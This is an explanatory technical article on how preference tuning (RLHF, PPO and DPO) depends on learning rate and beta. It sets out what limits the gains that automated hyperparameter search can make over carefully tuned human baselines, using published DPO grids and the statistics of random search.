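# How much preference tuning depends on its hyperparameters, and what that implies for automated tuning

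## Preference tuning and the settings it depends on

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage but often cannot answer a plain question, so developers turn it into an assistant through several further stages, called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts these stages into three kinds: imitation of example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference tuning mostly shapes style, tone and other qualities that people recognise more easily than define. Developers also use it to make models safer.

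Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early and influential version of the procedure to train InstructGPT at OpenAI, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had not been tuned this way. Recipes from 2026 have many more rounds and stages, as Lambert describes, and preference tuning is one of several components.

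Preference tuning can also make a model worse. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data under different settings, and some of the resulting models were worse than the original.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference tuning starts from the SFT checkpoint, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Mahadik and colleagues made theirs with two passes over about 1.9 million example conversations. Developers then use preference tuning rather than just adding more examples because good answers are expensive to write, and for properties like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an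 ideal one.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a mark on the better answer. For example, suppose the prompt asks for a short note declining a wedding invitation. One answer is a warm three-sentence note, and the other is a paragraph on the etiquette of declining invitations, with no note in it. The annotator marks the note. The pair doesn't record why the annotator chose the note or how much better it is. The annotator may be a person or another language model, and some datasets infer the mark from votes on public forums.

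A reward model turns a large collection of such pairs into a score for any answer. Developers often build it from the SFT checkpoint, replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

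Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives the wedding note 2.0 and the etiquette paragraph 1.0, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the note is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss on the pair is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between them, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

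Reward models are fairly rough predictors of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose judgements were in the training data, and 70% of those made by other labellers. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which the training labellers agreed with one another.

### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

Given a reward model, the obvious plan is to train the language model to write answers that score as high as possible. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. A language model that moves far enough away can collect high scores for bad answers (reward over-optimisation), or collapse onto a few phrasings that happen to score well. So the standard objective includes a charge for moving away:

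maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy called the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. E is an average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers drawn from the model in training, where each difference is the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they become less alike. The KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence.

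A toy case shows what β does. The wedding note and the etiquette paragraph are the only two possible answers, the reference model writes each half the time, and the rewards are 2.0 and 1.0 as before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to the objective, which is to multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 10, the best model writes the note 52% of the time. With β at 1, it writes the note 73% of the time, for a divergence of 0.11 from the reference model. With β at 0.1, it writes the note more than 99.99% of the time, which is fine only if the reward model is right about the two answers.

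The solution depends on r divided by β, so the same β is a weaker restraint when the reward model's scores are more spread out. In principle, a β that suits one reward model may therefore not suit another. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that score ranges differ a great deal between reward models, though they found their own training quite robust to these differences.

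Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises the objective by trial and error. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty for each token (a word or part of one). Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. Training raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on how much a single update can change these probabilities. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

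Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the best model's probabilities. The reward for an answer equals β times the log of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the reward model's pairwise loss can train the language model itself. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

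With a 13-billion-parameter model and about 60,000 preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues needed nine hours for DPO and three days for PPO, on large clusters of Google's TPU chips. Generating answers took up more than 95% of the PPO training time. However, DPO trains only on answers collected in advance, which they suggest may limit its exploration and hurt the result.

β has the same general meaning in both methods, with lower values allowing more movement. The reference model need not be the SFT checkpoint, however. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports runs that tune first on safety and then on helpfulness, and there the reference for the second stage is the output of the first, so that β limits movement away from a model that already has its safety training.

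### What a practitioner has to choose

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and β sets how strongly the objective resists movement away from the reference model. The batch size is the number of pairs or prompts behind each update. Together with the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it, the batch size fixes the number of steps. Beyond these numbers somebody has to pick the preference data and, for PPO, a reward model and a set of prompts. Two actual cases:

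| Setting | DPO, Mahadik and colleagues | PPO, Ivison and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | varied, mainly 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | varied, mainly 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a larger reward model |
| Batch size | 128 pairs | 64 prompts |
| Length of training | one pass, about 2,030 steps | one pass, about 900 steps |
| Data | 258,622 pairs | up to 60,908 prompts |
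| Reward model | none | 13 or 70 billion parameters |

The table leaves out many settings. Ivison and colleagues list 21 for PPO, including how randomly the model samples its answers and the cap on each update. Most people leave most of these at their customary values. Below, a configuration is one complete choice of the numerical settings, with data and method held fixed. A recipe is a configuration plus the data, the training objective and the order of the stages.

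### How researchers score the result

The usual measure of helpfulness is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to another model's. Ouyang and colleagues paid people to judge, but most researchers now use a judge model, a strong language model that reads both answers and picks one, because it is far cheaper. Judge models are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output. Some benchmarks partly correct for these biases. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length, and Arena-Hard shows the judge every pair in both orders.

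A win rate also depends on the opponent. Mahadik and colleagues compare their models with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers to 805 prompts on AlpacaEval, but with the SFT checkpoint from which the run began on Arena-Hard. A 60% win rate therefore means something quite different on each benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects to averaging win rates across opponents of unequal strength for the same reason.

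Elo ratings, which come from chess, get round this by placing every model on one scale. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, the chance that A wins a comparison is

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the Elo rating by 176 points over the SFT checkpoint. By the Elo formula, the tuned model should win about 73% of comparisons with that checkpoint. *The Token Games* (2026) notes that a gap of 100 points gives 64% and a gap of 400 gives 91%. Draws usually count as half a win. Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of play. To avoid this, *GenAI Arena* (2024) fits all the comparisons at once with the Bradley–Terry model.

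The curve that converts Elo differences into win rates is the same one that underlies the reward model, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Near parity the curve is nearly straight, and ten Elo points add about 1.4 percentage points to the win rate. A search that improved a model by ten points would therefore have it beating its predecessor 51.4% of the time.

Differences that small are hard to detect. Lambert reports that in the Olmo 3 open language model project, most post-training evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even with an unchanged evaluation set-up. Researchers also run tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics or general knowledge tests, to find skills that the tuning has damaged.

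Safety scores measure several things. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. Toxicity is the share of its outputs that a classifier flags as abusive or hateful; Ivison and colleagues measure it with ToxiGen, a set of prompts written to draw out hateful text about particular groups. A model can do well on both by refusing nearly everything, so a sensible evaluation also counts refusals of harmless requests. XSTest does this with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify refusals, then calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of unsafe prompts that the model refused. A model that refused all 450 prompts would score only 0.62 out of 1.

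None of these numbers directly measures harm. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because labellers had to guess too much about how the text would be used. They also told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A safety score can therefore test a model for qualities that its preference data did not prioritize.

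### Searching for a configuration

People usually tune by trying a few values and keeping the best. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ in pilot runs, then settled on the values an earlier project had recommended. In automated hyperparameter search, a program chooses the values to try, but a person still has to specify the ranges to explore, the score to maximise and the budget. The simplest programs draw configurations at random. Others fit a statistical model to the scores of finished runs and use it to propose the next configuration, and some stop weak runs early to free computing time for better ones. Each trial is a training run and takes substantial computing time. The 17 configurations that Mahadik and colleagues trained at 14 billion parameters each took about 165 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

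An automated search might find a configuration that scores higher than the one skilled people would have settled on, or it might reach the same score with less time and computing. Either improvement has to be measured against the results of people who have tuned seriously on the same model and data, because a bad configuration is easy to beat.

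## How the spread of results limits what search can gain

Let f(c) be the true score of configuration c: the average over many training runs with those settings, measured by an evaluation without random error. Let f* be the highest true score in the search space, and f_h the true score of the tuned human baseline, the configuration people reach after a serious search of their own on the target model and data. If a program searches the space and ends on configuration c, it improves on those people by

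f(c) − f_h = (f* − f_h) − (f* − f(c))

Here f* − f_h is the remaining gain, and f* − f(c) is the program's shortfall. The shortfall can't be negative, so no search of this space can add more than f* − f_h. The worst score in the space doesn't affect this limit.

The spread of results can differ greatly from the remaining gain. As an invented example, suppose that tuning a model can leave it anywhere from 100 Elo points below its SFT checkpoint to 180 points above.

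| Configuration | Elo relative to the SFT checkpoint | Most that search could add | Normalised regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst in the space | −100 | 280 | 1.00 |
| Inherited default | +60 | 120 | 0.43 |
| Tuned human baseline | +170 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Best in the space | +180 | 0 | 0.00 |

The 280-point spread is plausible, since Mahadik and colleagues measured 295 in one of their DPO grids. Yet a perfect search beats the tuned human baseline by only 10 points. It beats the inherited default, a configuration copied from another model or dataset without retuning, by 120 points and wins 67% of comparisons against it. But manual tuning would have gained 110 of those 120 points. Defaults can also be much worse than this one. Some of the configurations that Mahadik and colleagues carried over from another setting were the worst of those tested.

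Normalised regret, in the last column, is the shortfall divided by the spread:

regret(c) = (f* − f(c)) / (f* − f_worst)

Mahadik and colleagues compute regret from observed scores, after putting their benchmarks on a common scale and averaging them. Regret is useful for comparing experiments whose scores have different units, but its denominator depends on the worst configuration that somebody chose to include. Adding one absurd learning rate to the example, which leaves the model 500 points below its checkpoint, lowers the human baseline's regret from 0.04 to 0.015 without improving any model. Regret therefore has to be multiplied by the spread to give the possible gain in score.

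### What random search finds

Random search draws every configuration independently from fixed ranges, which makes its results easy to calculate. If a fraction q of configurations counts as good, one trial misses them with probability 1 − q, and n trials all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. So

P(at least one good configuration) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Random search needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of finding a configuration in the top 5%, and 299 for one in the top 1%. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) uses the same calculation for a target that fills 1% of the space. The calculation doesn't involve the number of hyperparameters, so random search needs no extra trials when settings that don't affect the score are added. Those settings make grid search much less efficient, because most of its trials repeat the same few values of the settings that matter.

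Being in the top 5% is only a rank, however. How much score it brings depends on the distribution of scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n trials lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral needs a computer, but (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, an approximation from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, comes within about 0.01 of it for the numbers of trials below.

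| Trials | Chance of reaching the top 5% | Chance of reaching the top 1% | Expected best, normal scores | Expected best, scores spread evenly up to a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 1.73 |

If scores are normally distributed, extending a search from 16 to 100 trials raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations, and the next 900 trials add about the same amount. Returns diminish because a new trial helps only if it beats every earlier one. After n trials, the next has a 1/(n + 1) chance of doing so, since all n + 1 are equally likely to be the best. That chance is 1 in 17 for the seventeenth trial and 1 in 1,001 for the 1,001st.

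The normal column still overstates what long searches gain, because a normal distribution has no maximum and real scores do. For *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 random configurations on each of three tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. Near the best configuration, the score behaved like the top of a smooth hill, with random noise added. On such a hill, the share of configurations within a distance δ of the best score is proportional to δ^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent directions in which the score falls. This description fitted the best 34% to 57% of configurations, depending on the task. In repeat experiments with other networks, γ was 2 for three image classifiers and 1 for two text classifiers,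 although the searches varied five to seven hyperparameters.

When γ is 2, scores near the top are spread evenly up to a hard ceiling. For simplicity, the last column of the table assumes that the whole distribution is spread evenly. Under that assumption, going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the expected best score by only 0.03 standard deviations. For any γ, the expected gap between the best score found and the ceiling shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/γ), where n is the number of trials. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Small-Scale Experiments* to decide how many trials to run at each model size. Halving the gap takes twice as many trials when γ is 2 and four times as many when γ is 4.

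The spread does affect what search can gain, since these gains are multiples of a standard deviation. Suppose people's tuning is about as good as the best of 16 random trials, a program runs 100 trials, and the standard deviation is 40 Elo points. The program should then gain 30 points over people's tuning if scores are normally distributed, and 7 if they are spread evenly up to a ceiling. Doubling the standard deviation would double both figures. But the shape of the distribution near the top changes the gain by a factor of four, and the distance from worst to best contains almost no information about that shape.

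People are also usually better than random search, trial for trial. Bergstra and Bengio compared the two on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network with up to 32 hyperparameters. Experts had tuned these by hand, with some small grids, using 41 trials per dataset on average. Random search, with 128 trials, did worse than the experts on three datasets, equally well on four and better on one. The experts had the advantage of carrying over what they learned from one dataset to the next, though people do this in practice too.

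The experts had not reached f*, though. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, published a year earlier, applied adaptive search to the hardest of these problems and got significantly better results than the best previously reported. Search has more room to improve on experts' choices when there are thirty-two interacting settings than when there are only the two or three that people usually vary in DPO.

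Model size may also affect how much improvement people leave for automated search to find. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues measure the share of random configurations that land within 0.1 bits per character of the best pretraining loss. It rises from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. By the formula above, a 95% chance of at least one such configuration takes 37 trials for the smaller models and 10 for the larger. If preference tuning followed the same trend, people would get close to f* quickly on large models, leaving little for a program to add. That is far from certain, because these are pretraining runs on tiny models, and a variant of the network with differently placed normalisation layers stayed hard to tune as it grew.

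### Winners that are partly lucky

Each score observed in a real search is f(c) plus noise from the random seed of the training run, the choice of test prompts and the judge. Picking the highest score therefore selects for good luck as well as good settings.

Suppose the true scores of the candidates have standard deviation σ_true and the noise has standard deviation σ_noise, with both normal and independent of each other. Then the expected real share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is

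σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²)

If the true scores of 16 configurations and the noise from training and evaluation both have a standard deviation of 10 Elo points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 14.1. The winner should then appear to lead the average by 1.77 × 14.1, or 25 points. On average, half of that lead is noise, so someone who retrains and retests the winning configuration should expect a lead of 12.5 points.

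Training and testing every configuration four times and averaging the results cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the share of variance due to real differences to 80%. The winner then appears to lead by 20 points and really leads by 16. If the same 64 runs went to 64 different configurations, one run each, the winner would appear to lead by 33 points and really lead by about 17. Trying more configurations therefore gives a slightly better model here, but a much less accurate estimate of how good it is.

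The share of the winner's lead over the average that is real depends on which candidates are compared. In a wide search that includes very bad configurations, the true differences are large and nearly all of the lead is real. Among the few good configurations from which the search makes its final choice, the true differences are smaller but the noise is not, so less of the lead is real. Lourie, He and Cho retrained selected configurations of their image classifier 128 times each and found about the same amount of noise in all of them except the bad ones. Nobody can calculate this share properly for most preference-tuning experiments, because researchers rarely repeat runs. Mahadik and colleagues, for instance, trained each configuration with one seed.

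Noise can even create an apparent gain where there is none. If every configuration is equally good and scores have noise of 10 Elo points, a program that tries 100 configurations will report a best score about 11 points higher, on average, than people who try 8. A fair comparison retrains the best configuration from each search with new seeds and scores both on prompts that were not used to choose them.

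Bergstra and Bengio address a related problem, that several trials can have nearly the same validation score, by reporting a weighted average of all the trials' test scores instead of picking one winner. To set the weights, they repeatedly draw hypothetical validation scores for all trials, each within its own margin of error, and count how often each trial scores best.

### How much tuning went into the baseline

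If two sides have searched for different lengths of time, their best scores differ for that reason alone. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore recommend reporting the expected best validation score as a curve over the number of trials. No extra training is necessary, because the scores from one random search are enough to estimate the curve:

expected best of n = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

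The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials at or below (or strictly below) each score. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to come out too low, and they derived an unbiased version. The original formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so it can count one trial twice and miss the best one.

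Even with the correction, the ranking of two methods can depend on the budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on classifying sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression was ahead for budgets below about 10 trials, and the neural network was ahead for larger ones. They also estimated how much search it would take to match published results. For one well-known reading-comprehension model, random search needed about 55 trials and 18 GPU-days before its expected best score matched the published one. The paper that introduced the model had not reported how it was tuned.

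That was normal at the time. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Without the number of trials and the ranges, a reader can't tell whether a baseline was tuned by a human or used inherited defaults. In the invented example above, the remaining gain over a tuned baseline is 10 points, while the apparent gain over an inherited default is 120.

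### Higher scores, lower costs and fewer hours

The bound f* − f_h limits how much search can raise the score with the same number of training runs. Search can also reach the same score with fewer runs, and the bound does not limit that speedup. In the invented example, if people need 40 runs to reach +170 and a program needs 10, the speedup is 4 even if the program never finds a better score.

A tiny gain in score and a large speedup can be two measures of the same result. In the last column of the table of trials, the best of 100 is only 0.17 standard deviations above the best of 16. A smarter method that reached the level of 100 random trials in 16 would be about six times as fast as random search, or 0.17 standard deviations better with the same number of trials. The flatter the curve is near the top, the more the speedup depends on the exact score chosen as the target.

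Bergstra and Bengio's random search used three times as many trials as the experts did, and so more computing, but it took less of the researchers' time because nobody had to look at the results of one trial before starting the next. A laboratory with idle processors and busy staff might reasonably prefer it.

Faster tuning speeds up a whole project only in proportion to tuning's share of the work. Amdahl's law, which comes from parallel computing, gives the result for a stage that takes share p of the work and becomes s times faster:

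overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If tuning takes 20% of a project and becomes ten times faster, the project becomes 1.22 times faster. Even if tuning were instantaneous, the project would be only 1.25 times faster. If tuning takes 5% of the project, the limit is 1.05 times. The share must be measured in the same unit as the speedup, and it can vary a lot between units. For example, tuning might take half of a project's computing and a tenth of its researchers' time.

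The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, which may well change if tuning takes fewer resources. People often inherit defaults because a proper search takes too many. If it took fewer, they could retune for every new model and dataset, and the gain in those cases should be measured against the inherited default, with its gap of 120 points in the example. Automation could then raise scores considerably without ever beating an expert who had taken the time to tune.

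### When the bound stops being useful

For any given search space, score and amount of training per run, the bound on what search can gain is true by definition. But estimates of its size can be wrong, and people usually make them by subtracting a human result from the best result in a grid.

The grid may be too narrow or too coarse. Its best point can lie at an edge, as the best β did for Mahadik and colleagues, or the true optimum can fall between two grid points. Either way, the grid's best true score is below f*, so the estimated remaining gain is too low. Luck in the winning run raises the estimate. The larger of the two errors is hard to identify in advance, but extending the range and rerunning the winning configuration will usually reveal it.

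The people doing the tuning may also have done it less well than they thought. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives an example from pretraining. With 4 random configurations per model size, Lourie and colleagues could see no regular relation between model size and loss, and with 16 the relation was still too noisy to estimate. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Sixteen trials would be a respectable search in many papers, but it left these small models badly tuned. In such a case, an estimate based on better-tuned models would understate the remaining gain.

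Most important, people can change the search space. New preference data, another training objective or an extra stage can raise f* itself, and a bound calculated for learning rates and β doesn't cover such changes. In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments with ordinary neural networks, eight random trials over seven hyperparameters were enough to match or beat grids averaging 100 trials. Adding options for preprocessing the data, many of them harmful, lowered the good fraction q, and random search then took 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. But the added options also raised f*, and from 64 trials on, the larger space gave better models than the smaller one had.

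Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, studied a much larger space, in which two language-model agents chose both network architectures and numerical settings for detecting collisions in dashcam video. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, and hyperparameters within an architecture for 6%. Variance is another measure of spread, however, and some of the architectures were very poor. One image-based option had an average precision of 0.556, compared with 0.92 for the best option, and a competent engineer might have dropped it after one run. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show that nearly all the room for improvement lies in architecture. Li compares the agents with random and Bayesian search rather than with engineers who had tuned for the task, so how much search could gain over such engineers in that space is unknown.

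People can also make choices outside the search space. If an expert has used a dataset or a training trick that the program isn't allowed to try, f_h can be higher than f*, and then even a perfect search can't match the expert's result.

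## Learning rate and β in direct preference optimisation

People who tune DPO mostly vary the learning rate and β. The best value of each depends on the other, and the gradient of the loss shows why.

### How β enters the gradient

In symbols, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

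r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the one that cancels in the pairwise loss. With the model in training, π, in the place of π*, the loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

loss = −log σ(βh), with h = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

The quantity h is zero at the start of training and grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The gradient is

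∇loss = −β · σ(−βh) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−βh), is the weight of the pair, and β appears in it twice. At the start the weight is β/2, so a higher β pulls harder. But the weight also fades as h grows, and it fades sooner when β is high. It is down to a fifth of its starting value when βh reaches 2.2, which means h = 22 for a β of 0.1 and h = 220 for a β of 0.01. (Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so 220 is less extreme than it looks. With two answers of 300 tokens each, it takes an average change in each token's probability by a factor of about 1.4.)

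| β | Weight at h = 0 | h = 50 | h = 100 | h = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 0.0027 | 0.0012 |
| 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.0048 | 0.0007 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0007 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

With plain gradient descent, doubling β and halving the learning rate would leave the first update unchanged. But most people train with a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. This removes most of the effect of a constant factor like the β that multiplies the gradient, so β mainly affects the relative weights of different pairs. With β at 0.01, a pair at h = 50 still has 76% of the weight of a pair that the model has not begun to learn. With β at 0.1, it has about 1%, and training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

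The learning rate largely determines how fast h grows. With the same β, nearly every pair can stay active to the end of a run at a low learning rate, while most can become inactive early at a high one. A sweep of β at one learning rate therefore finds the best β only for that learning rate.

The two settings also have opposing effects in practice. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a joint sweep for a model that edits molecules to improve their properties. Raising the learning rate generally made more edits succeed but left the molecules less similar to the originals. Raising β had the opposite effects, with diminishing returns at the high end.

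β has a side effect, too. The reference model's own log-probabilities sit inside h, so β multiplies them as well. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that two reference models can rank a pair of answers the same way while one is far more confident than the other, and that DPO will treat them differently. Cho proposes a separate coefficient for the reference model. Without one, a β that suits one SFT checkpoint may not suit a more confident checkpoint trained on the same examples.

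The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has judged. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this fall to a few tokens. After DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in an answer had typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. This is probably one way that badly chosen settings leave a model worse than its SFT checkpoint.

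### The landscape for five sizes of one model

The widest published grid is from Mahadik and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained every size with the same nine core configurations, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then extended the grid at each size towards the learning rates that looked promising, for 70 configurations in all. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks, which use a judge model to compare answers, and on seven static benchmarks, which cover areas such as science, arithmetic, common sense and following format instructions.

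The 295-point Elo gap comes from 16 of the 18 configurations at 4 billion parameters, with learning rates from 1 to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. By the Elo formula, the best of these should beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. If DPO's 176-point gain over the SFT checkpoint, which had no preference tuning, belongs to the best of the 16, the worst is about 119 points below the checkpoint and would lose to it in two comparisons out of three. The full spread may be wider, because the 16 leave out the two lowest learning rates that Mahadik and colleagues tried at this size, and the lowest, 4 × 10⁻⁷, gave the best average on the chat benchmarks.

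Mahadik and colleagues give neither a median nor a count of near-best configurations for their Elo ratings, but their regret figures show that scores can change sharply between neighbouring configurations, by an amount that depends on the model. Among the nine core configurations at 4 billion parameters, the best on all eleven benchmarks had a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01. Doubling that learning rate gave a regret of 0.997, practically the worst of the nine. At 14 billion parameters, doubling the best core learning rate lowered the score by 0.78 of the range. At 8 billion, doubling it lowered the score by only 0.22 of the range, and quadrupling it by 0.29.

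The best combination of learning rate and β changes with model size, and how it changes depends on the benchmarks. Each cell below gives the learning rate in units of 10⁻⁶, followed by β.

| Parameters | Configurations | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 4, 0.01 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 8, 0.01 |
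| 4 billion | 18 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.01 |

On the chat benchmarks, the best learning rate falls twentyfold between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then stays put. On all eleven it rises once and then falls, also twentyfold. On the static benchmarks there is no clear trend, and at 8 billion parameters they favour a learning rate ten times higher than the chat benchmarks do. Three Llama models, trained on the nine core configurations only, show a similar split. From 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate on chat falls from 4 to 2 to 1 × 10⁻⁶, while on all eleven benchmarks it goes from 2 to 4 and stays there. (The largest Llama comes from a different release, so this isn't a clean series.)

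The exact winners are uncertain because each configuration was run with one seed and the ranking depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. When Mahadik and colleagues resampled the benchmarks behind each average, the same core configuration ranked first in 48% to 71% of resamples for all eleven benchmarks, and in 52% to 94% for the chat group. These effects are far too small to explain a gap of 295 points, but the order of the top few configurations may well be partly luck.

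### A best value at the edge of the grid

The best β was 0.01 for every size of Qwen3 on all eleven benchmarks. This was the lowest value tested, so the true best could be lower, such as 0.008 or 0.001.

Other work suggests that the optimal β can indeed be lower. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried DPO with β from 0.001 to 0.1 in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. The best value was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, neither at the edge of the range. Im and colleagues tried three values for each of three models, and the lowest was best each time, at 0.03 for two models and 0.01 for the third. A search only around the customary default of 0.1 would have missed the best region in all of these experiments.

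A low β is not always best, though. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to another preference dataset, the best β for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters rose to the highest value in the core grid, paired with the highest learning rate.

### Why smaller sweeps find less sensitivity

Several smaller studies from 2026 report much milder effects. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covers paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label is the preferred answer and the wrong label is the rejected one. The learning rate hardly affected scores, though the lowest value did slightly better. Differences between β values were modest, and 0.2 did best.

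*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to assess legal answers:

| Setting | Values tried | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 70.1, 71.8, 73.7, 72.9 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.5, 73.7 |
| Adapter rank | 8, 16, 32 | 71.0, 72.2, 73.7 |

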